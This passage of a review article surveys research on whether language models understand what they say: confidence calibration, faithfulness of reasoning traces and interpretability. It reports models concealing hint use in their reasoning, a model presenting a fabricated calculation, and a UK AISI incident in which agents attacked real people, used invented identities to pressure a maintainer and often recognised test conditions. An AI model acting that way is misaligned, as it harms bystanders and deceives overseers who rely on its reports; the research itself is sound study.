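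*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Their stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict whether the models declined to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

The argument is weaker for reasoning models because it relies on token probabilities being a better guide to correctness than stated confidence. In four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make with reasoning models, stated confidence was the better guide. He suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread through its trace, so the probability of the final answer captures little of it. Even on his account, stated confidence is informative. With his standard prompt, every model abstained more often on its wrong answers than on its right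 ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. High stated confidence is some evidence that an answer is right, and stronger evidence that the model would not withdraw it.

Researchers can also count how often a model repeats the same answer instead of relying on its stated confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 graduate students who collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. Agreement was only a weak sign of correctness, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

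### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a well-known explanation of why models give confident wrong answers. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

To produce only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has only been through pre-training, has an error rate at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in an even mix of true and false ones, minus some correction terms. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains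 no errors.

This explains wrong answers but not overconfidence, because base models are fairly well calibrated. The argument attributes overconfidence to what happens after the base model is trained. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is never worse. Developers who improve their models' scores on such tests therefore reward guessing.

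Deducting c points for an error changes the incentive to guess. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)c points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI's web article of the same title, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table subtracts one point for each error.

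| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, with penalty | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The argument better explains why models answer when they should abstain than why they state 98% when they should state 82%. A test that scores only the answers would not penalise a model that guessed at every question but reported low confidence in its guesses. Post-training probably also inflates the percentages. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared the base and post-trained versions of its six models, using token probabilities. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised ECE by 0.13,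 and the chat format added another 0.03. Michael and colleagues, among others, suggest that human judges prefer assured answers and so reward assurance whether or not it is justified. Neither explanation accounts for underconfidence on easy questions, which fits regression to the mean much better.

### Evidence on remedies

If tests reward guessing, the obvious remedy is to change how they award points. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" tests, in which the model is told the penalty for an error. Changing the penalty while keeping the question the same would also be a good perturbation test of how a model handles uncertainty. A model that can judge its own chances of being right should abstain more often as the penalty rises.

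More reasoning seems to help up to a point. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at the highest. The reasoning models' better results on LifeEval also suggest that reasoning helps, although those models differed from the others in other ways too.

Asking models to rate something other than their confidence may also help predict their errors. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate several things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, their ability and the effort required. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. Effort was most useful on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence were most useful on tasks that relied on recall. For each model,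 the best single rating beat confidence by about 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average (on a scale of 100). Some of that advantage comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. A user would have to choose one beforehand, and effort would be the most sensible choice for a reasoning task.

Users who keep records can also correct a model's percentages. Someone who knows that GPT-5.6 Sol is right about 82% of the time when it states 98% confidence on document questions can read 98% as 82%. But this correction works only for questions of similar difficulty. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra resolved only three of the eight conjectures to which it gave chances of 80% to 89%, so subtracting 16 points would have left those estimates far too high.

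## Evidence from inside the model on whether explanations describe its reasoning

Researchers test whether a model's explanation of its answer matches how it reached that answer. They either change something in the prompt that affects the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, or trace the computation inside the model and compare it with the explanation.

### Hints that change the answer

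Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question but switches to C when the prompt adds that a professor favours C. The professor's opinion evidently affected the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), planting cues in the prompt such as an expert's suggestion or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

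In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that write reasoning traces. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that failed to acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged it less than 2% of the time in their traces.

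Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises these experiments and extends them to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Overall, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it changed the answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgement, so the model hadn't necessarily improved.

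The share of traces counted as faithful can depend heavily on the standard used. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one classifier counted 97.3% of traces as faithful and another only 53.9%. The generous classifier accepted any mention of the professor, while the strict one required the answer to depend on the professor's view. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the model's own conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh on the strict classifier and first on the generous one, even though Young says that the models' relative rankings are stable across the classifiers.

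Under the strict standard, traces were least faithful (35.5%) when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. But this hint changed the answer in only about 11% of trials, compared with 54% for a hint that described a stolen answer key. Young compared each answer given with a hint to a single answer given without one, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint. Such changes would make up a larger share of all changes when the hint is weak, and a trace is not unfaithful if it omits a hint that had no effect.

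Users who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt only asked the models to select an answer, so brevity may explain much of the difference.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in answers to ordinary benchmark questions, for instance by checking whether a model argued for the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions. Models trained to write reasoning traces were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

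### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

Hint tests need models that fall for hints, and newer models do so less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer, which is another language model, then predicts the first model's verdict on a patient who differs in one or two details. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If A is the accuracy of these predictions, the normalised gain is:

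(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped observers make predictions, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

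The explanations may have helped mainly because they were sensible, whether or not they described what the model did. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the Claude 4.5 models, the gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%. Across the five model families, the substitutes provided about 88% to 95% of the original gain. A model's own explanations seem to contain some information about its reasons that the substitutes lack, but this information accounts for only a small part of the explanations' usefulness.

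Larger models often explain their answers more faithfully, though not always. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained an answer by editing the text so that their own answer would change. The success rate of these edits rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models explained themselves more faithfully, but found no clear trend among proprietary models.

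Another test, close to the test for basing described earlier, is to change the explanation and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, this changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". That seems too strong, because the tasks were school maths problems and judging whether a text was positive or negative, where a capable model can easily work out a missing step again. A sentence can accurately describe a step in the model's reasoning even if the model could reach the answer without that sentence.

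Developers have not agreed on how to test whether a model's explanations describe its reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer had reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests as of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI published some results but used different methods.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

All these tests compare a model's outputs with one another. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the criticism that such tests measure consistency and don't show how the model works internally.

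Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal processing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a replacement network that imitates this processing with 30 million features. Each feature is a unit that often responds to something a person can recognise, such as rabbits or numbers ending in 6. They mapped how the active features influenced one another to form a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as predicted.

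When the model added 36 and 59, it used two pathways in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92 by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60. The other computed only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the sum in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic "in its head".

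Other models seem to add in ways that people don't. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating those points. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, describes how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers using remainders. For 6 + 8, the model computes the sum's remainders in parallel: 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Together with other remainders, these identify the sum as 14.

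Claude's explanation of how it added did not match what it did, but its method worked well beyond simple sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number, which here gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. Reusing the mechanism in such an unfamiliar setting is better evidence that the model understands addition than a textbook description of carrying.

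In another problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which was too hard for it to calculate. When the user mentioned getting 4, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the supposed calculation changed to match. But when a problem required the square root of 64, the model always calculated 8, whatever answer the user suggested. The model's explanations of the addition and the cosine were both unfaithful, but only the cosine explanation concealed the lack of a sound method.

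These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even for those it captures only a fraction of the computation, so they can't rule out that the model did some calculation of the cosine that they couldn't see. Anthropic reported in 2025 that interpreting a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, so tracing a current model's reasoning over thousands of words this way would be very hard.

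### Whether models form a general picture of a subject

Addition is a narrow skill. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels at which a model can grasp the connections within a subject.

| Level | What the model has developed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that connects different descriptions of one thing | A Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to several languages and to images |
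| State of the world | Connections between features that represent facts, some of which it can update | A model that keeps track of an Othello board |
| Principled | A compact mechanism that replaces many memorised facts | A network that memorises examples for a long time, then suddenly starts solving new ones |

They argue that a single model can have all of these alongside shallow shortcuts. On this view, it makes more sense to ask which mechanism handles a particular task than to ask whether the model understands in general.

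Othello-GPT is a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers excluded about a quarter of the possible games from its training, and it still gave legal moves in those games. They then used probes, simple programs that learn to read information from a model's internal activity. With these probes, the researchers could determine almost perfectly whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's.

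A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used its internal record of the board, the researchers altered the record of one disc. The model then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it used the record. The model seemed to rely on the record less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were then good enough.

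Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test, which is whether a model uses its supposed picture of a subject to learn something new. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled examples, and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores:

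R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

R measures how consistently a model treats sequences that lead to the same board, and D measures how well it tells different boards apart. A model that always predicts 0 gets a perfect R of 1 but a D of 0. The Othello models had only a weak tendency to do both. They tended to group boards by which moves were legal next.

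In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. The model's predictions implied a nonsensical law, which changed depending on the part of the data.

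The model was more like Kepler, who could predict orbits from their shapes, than Newton, who could explain them. But its training didn't require more than that, because the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict every orbit. A large language model has also been trained on text about Newton's laws and might apply them through a completely different process.

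The Othello results are consistent with each other. A model can use a record of the board to find legal moves, yet fail to use that record when it has to learn something else about boards. Its understanding would then extend to new games but not to new tasks.

### Tracing mistakes caused by trivial rewording

Internal analysis can also help explain why models fail the perturbation tests described earlier. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested three small models from 2023 and 2024 on 677 school maths problems and on reworded versions that changed only the names or the format of the numbers, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". Mistral-7B solved the original but not the reworded version in 45.1% of pairs, Llama-3-8B in 33.5% and Qwen2.5-7B in 28.8%. These figures leave out wrong answers that became right, so they overstate any net loss of accuracy.

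Mistral's rate was 63.1% when only the number format changed. This is surprisingly high, and grading may be part of the reason. A model asked about "5 dollars" might write "18 dollars" where the answer key has "18", and a strict grader would mark it wrong.

For 60 failures per model, Han and colleagues copied internal activity from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama, three for Mistral and none for Qwen. The researchers conclude that Llama's failures pass through a bottleneck, while Mistral's and Qwen's are spread through the network.

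Their other results make this less certain. Switching off one part of a single layer restored the right answer in 29 of Qwen's 60 failures, which would be surprising if those failures had no particular location. The researchers tried every layer, so some of these recoveries may have been luck. Copying activity from a successful run may also carry over the answer itself without repairing the reasoning. When the researchers used what they had learned to try to fix Llama's failures, their best method corrected only 12.2%.

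### People also misreport their reasons

An unfaithful explanation doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding, because people give unfaithful explanations too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

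This objection works well for the addition example. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a sound, general way of adding, and its mistaken account of that method doesn't show that it can't add, just as a cyclist who explains balance wrongly can still ride. The objection doesn't work for the cosine answer, because the evidence against understanding there is that the model took its result from the user. The unfaithful explanation only made this harder to notice.

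The comparison with people also works less well for procedures that people learn deliberately. Someone who says they carried the 1 usually did, so a teacher can use a pupil's account to work out where a sum went wrong. Claude's account would mislead the teacher, because it suggests that the likely mistake in 36 + 59 is forgetting the carry and getting 85. The mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues traced could also give 105 if the rough estimate were too high.

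Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who guessed what had influenced people's judgments gave much the same reasons as the people themselves. They concluded that both groups relied on common ideas about what usually influences a judgment. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by swapping explanations between models and found that a model's own explanations were slightly more useful than another model's. The tasks were too different to show whether models or people know their own reasons better, but people, like models, give reasons that an outsider could have supplied.

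A false explanation can mislead the people who rely on it even when the model's judgments are consistent. GPT-5.2 may have consistently preferred to save women, in which case only its explanation was wrong. But anyone who believed it was following a principle of not taking active measures would have expected it to let the car continue when the women were in the car's path.

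## Observations of models in real use

The experiments described so far isolate one cause at a time, but they often use questions that few people would ask and models that developers have since replaced. Observing models in use shows how current systems handle problems that somebody wants solved, and what harm their mistakes can do. However, observers can rarely hold everything else constant, so they often can't tell why a model failed, and they may not know how often it fails. When a company announces that its model has proved a conjecture, outsiders don't usually learn how many other conjectures it tried. The forecasting study described earlier avoided this by fixing its list of problems in advance. Many of the studies in this section compromise by putting realistic questions to current systems and having experts judge the answers.

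### Proofs of open problems

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) accompanied the release of a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

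In Lean, every definition and every step of a proof is code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so confident writing can't get a flawed proof accepted. The model also can't have memorised the proof of a problem that nobody had solved. A checked proof of an open conjecture is therefore very strong evidence that a model can make sound judgments on new inputs, at least in mathematics.

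The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement that someone entered. If that statement leaves out a condition, as the wording of two problems in the forecasting study did, the kernel may accept a proof of an easier problem. The risk is smaller for a famous conjecture, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof and many experts can compare it with the original.

The kernel also doesn't check the prose around a proof. A paper might misidentify the key idea or give a misleading reason why earlier attempts failed, and the Lean version would still pass. The prose isn't always the model's own work, either. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results that an internal version of its Astra model found in August 2026. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote the Lean versions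 afterwards. For an earlier OpenAI result in geometry, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

An expert can accept a model's proof before understanding it. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum parallel repetition, which concerns how the chance of winning many copies of a game at once falls as the number of copies grows. He left a stronger version open, and OpenAI later sent him a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but says he will need time to digest it. He could already see that it starts where his own paper stopped and uses tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know collectively. He found OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". That could mean the model understands the problem in a way that is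 hard to put into words, or just that the document is badly written.

Proofs that haven't been checked by machine take much more work to judge. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set research problems whose solutions they haven't published. OpenAI (2026) submitted written attempts in February and, after hearing from experts, thought that at least five had a high chance of being correct. For a second batch, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems together earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems, though any single system may have solved fewer. Because the mathematicians chose the problems and counted the failures, this result is a better guide to how often models succeed than a list of announced proofs.

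### Research calculations in physics

Physicists have run a similar test of everyday research work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 problems with unpublished answers from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one, which makes this a perturbation test based on real research. The researchers ran each agent once with web search and once without it.

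| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The small differences between the columns suggest that the models had memorised much of the physics literature, since many problems depend on formulas that a person would have to look up. But the published formulas weren't enough. One problem moved a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its formulas without adapting them. Even Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake in a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, where it used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the prompt. It avoided this mistake when it had no web access.

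With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other agent solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the question's wording.

The contributors had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected versions in every case. This is impressive, but the rechecking favoured the model. Nobody had a reason to recheck an answer that matched the original solution, so any errors shared by Astra and an expert would have gone unnoticed. Such errors are possible because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

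Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found that faulty marking is common. Physicists reviewed 152 cases from three existing tests in which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They blamed the model for only four and blamed the question, the answer key or the grader for the other 148. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

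GPT-5.6 Sol's reported score on CritPt, a harder test, was 32.3%. When the physicists graded the model against their own solutions to 56 of the 70 problems, it scored 82.6%, before they reworded any questions. Those 56 problems may have been easier than the other 14, but even if the model had failed all 14, it would have scored about 66% overall. Some apparent failures of understanding in older test results are therefore probably grading errors.

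Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so their results don't show whether Astra's explanations were any good. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also graded the parts of each problem. Without access to other material, five models fully solved between 18.6% and 74.4% of the problems that changed the conditions of a published theory. Tools helped four of them complete more problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. These problems may be harder than those in *TheoPhysEval*. Even so, a model can reach a correct final answer with a gap in its argument, and someone who wants to learn from the explanation will need the missing part.

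### Questions about current facts

Most people ask chatbots about more ordinary things, and the answers often depend on facts that change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of these questions, which range from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the models' answers with their own and judged whether the models' answers were accurate, up to date, consistent, balanced and open about sources and uncertainty.

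Asking a chatbot the same question every day can reveal errors that a single test would miss. If the chatbot answers wrongly on one day in ten, a researcher who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing no error, while one who asks daily for ten weeks should see about seven. A user who gets a wrong answer has no way of knowing that the chatbot would have answered correctly, and also confidently, the next day.

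Full Fact describes the overall results as mixed. The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented old information as current or failed to notice that a policy or figure had changed. Others stated a rule as if it covered the whole United Kingdom when it applied in only one part. A chatbot would make this mistake if it told someone in Scotland that they must pay the English prescription charge. Clear failures of consistency were rarer, occurring in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

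These day-to-day changes are hard to interpret. A model can produce different text each time it answers the same question, a web search can return different pages, and a developer can update the product overnight. Only the first is clearly a sign of unstable judgment in the model. An outside observer sees only the finished product and can't tell these causes apart, but an experimenter could by fixing the model version and the search results. A changed answer may also be correct if the facts have changed, so the fact-checkers have to keep their own answers up to date.

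Chatbots seem to handle newly invented falsehoods less well than long-running public debates. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published articles about them. Before the articles appeared, a chatbot may have had little information to draw on, although its answer could have acknowledged this. Errors made after publication are harder to excuse in models that could search the web.

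### Audits of medical answers

Error rates are easier to calculate in medical audits, because clinicians grade a fixed set of answers. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, graders assessed answers to patients' questions about breathing and lung problems without knowing which model had written each one. They judged 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers clinically acceptable, compared with 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. Major safety errors appeared in five of ChatGPT's answers, nine of Gemini's and fifteen of Grok's. Even ChatGPT's rate of one in thirty is worrying, because very many people consult it about their health. Deciding whether patients are worse off, though, would require knowing how they would have fared with a search engine or no advice.

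Results vary a lot between subjects. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* found factual errors in none of the 24 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking and in nine of the 24 from DeepSeek-V3.2. With so few answers, GPT-5.4 Thinking's true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability*, which covered a painful bladder condition, found that each of five chatbots gave between three and five unsafe answers out of 58.

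Advice about what treatment to seek produced more problems. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared four chatbots' advice on straightening teeth with an expert consensus. Reviewers had safety concerns about 6 of ChatGPT's 40 answers, 8 of Claude's, 17 of Copilot's and 25 of Gemini's. At least one reviewer found overconfident wording in 19 of Gemini's 25 worrying answers, but no reviewer found any in Copilot's 17. In nearly all of those 17, Copilot failed to send the patient for an examination they needed. Advice can leave out something essential without sounding overconfident, so a patient who relied on tone as a warning sign would have missed all 17.

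BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit in which researchers put 250 questions to five chatbots in February 2025. Half of the answers could have steered someone towards an ineffective treatment or harm, and the chatbots declined to answer only twice. But the researchers had written the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the figure. The figure therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary patient would have received such answers, even at the time.

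### An agent that attacked despite calling it harmful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July of a computer security exercise in which agents had to complete a challenge on a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that took part in 43 runs, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

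AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so these rates don't apply to the products the public uses. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

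In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which it replayed the scenario. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. It attacked anyway, and telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

Laboratory experiments had already found models that state a principle and then don't follow it, but in this case the failure could have hurt someone. Mythos 5 didn't necessarily lack understanding. It may have recognised the harm but given more weight to finishing its task, much as a smoker can understand the dangers of smoking and still smoke. Or it may have judged the action harmful only when asked, and not while it was working. Asking the model mid-run, just before it acts, would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, the model's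 statements about attacks were a poor guide to whether it would carry one out.

The model may also have treated the whole scenario as fictional, even when told otherwise, though the evidence on this was mixed, according to AISI's August report. The same doubt applies to the October account's finding that newer Claude models attacked less. Those models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect suspicion rather than better judgment. The improvement does not extend to every developer. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

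### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks, where results can be definitively checked, and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason for such a gap is that, during training, developers can automatically reward a correct proof or number but not good advice or a well-chosen research question.

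The physics results fit this view. Chandra and colleagues say that the agents that solve their problems well are poor at choosing problems themselves. In their experience, agents dwell on details that physicists find dull, and don't readily switch to a simpler question when the first proves too hard. They stress that these are impressions from their own work and conversations, and that they can't quantify them.

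AISI's case also fits this pattern. The agents were very persistent in trying to complete security challenges, and completion is easy to check. Mythos 5 failed at choosing acceptable methods, which requires judgment.

Full Fact's findings fit less well, because many of the errors it describes concern verifiable facts. Anyone can look up whether a rule applies in Wales or whether a figure is out of date, yet the chatbots got some of these questions wrong. The Lean proofs differ in that a program checked them before anyone relied on them, while nobody checks a chatbot's answer about voter identification before the user reads it. So whether something checks the answer may matter more than whether the task is verifiable in principle.

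The 2025 medical audit comes closest to a direct comparison because the same chatbots answered both closed and open-ended questions. The open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. But these questions typically asked for a list, and an answer with eight recommendations has eight chances to include a bad one. Some of the difference may therefore come from longer answers rather than weaker judgment on open-ended questions.

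None of these studies shows that the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing. Showing that would require testing successive models on both kinds of task, with the same questions and standards. Even the trend on verifiable tasks is uncertain, because Ansari and colleagues found faulty marking, and scores can jump when someone corrects the answer key. The medical audits of open-ended answers found half to be problematic in early 2025 and between 12% and 26% to be unacceptable in the later lung study, but they used different questions and graders, so the drop can't be used to measure progress. If some of that drop is real, models have also improved at open-ended advice, and the gap could be growing, shrinking or staying the same.

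## Experiments on how readers judge fluent explanations

Someone who asks a chatbot about voter identification can often judge the answer only by its wording. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. People also tend to assume that a language model's abilities go together as a person's do, just as they might expect a friend who always corrects other people's grammar to write good sentences too. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on how people make these generalisations about language models.

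Researchers vary how an answer sounds and ask people how much they believe it, to test whether a fluent style is enough to make an answer seem knowledgeable. If it is, the common impression that models understand what they explain is not evidence that they do.

### Fluent, chatty and warm chatbots

Credibility ratings alone can't show whether readers notice errors. If people rated a fluent chatbot that made mistakes as highly as a curt one that made none, they might have missed the mistakes, or they might have noticed every one but given the chatbot a higher rating because it wrote well.

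*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar on whether a conversational style makes people more likely to believe false health claims. Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant asked it one question and got a wrong answer, and the answers varied in how conversational they were. Participants found the more conversational answers more credible, even when the claims were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

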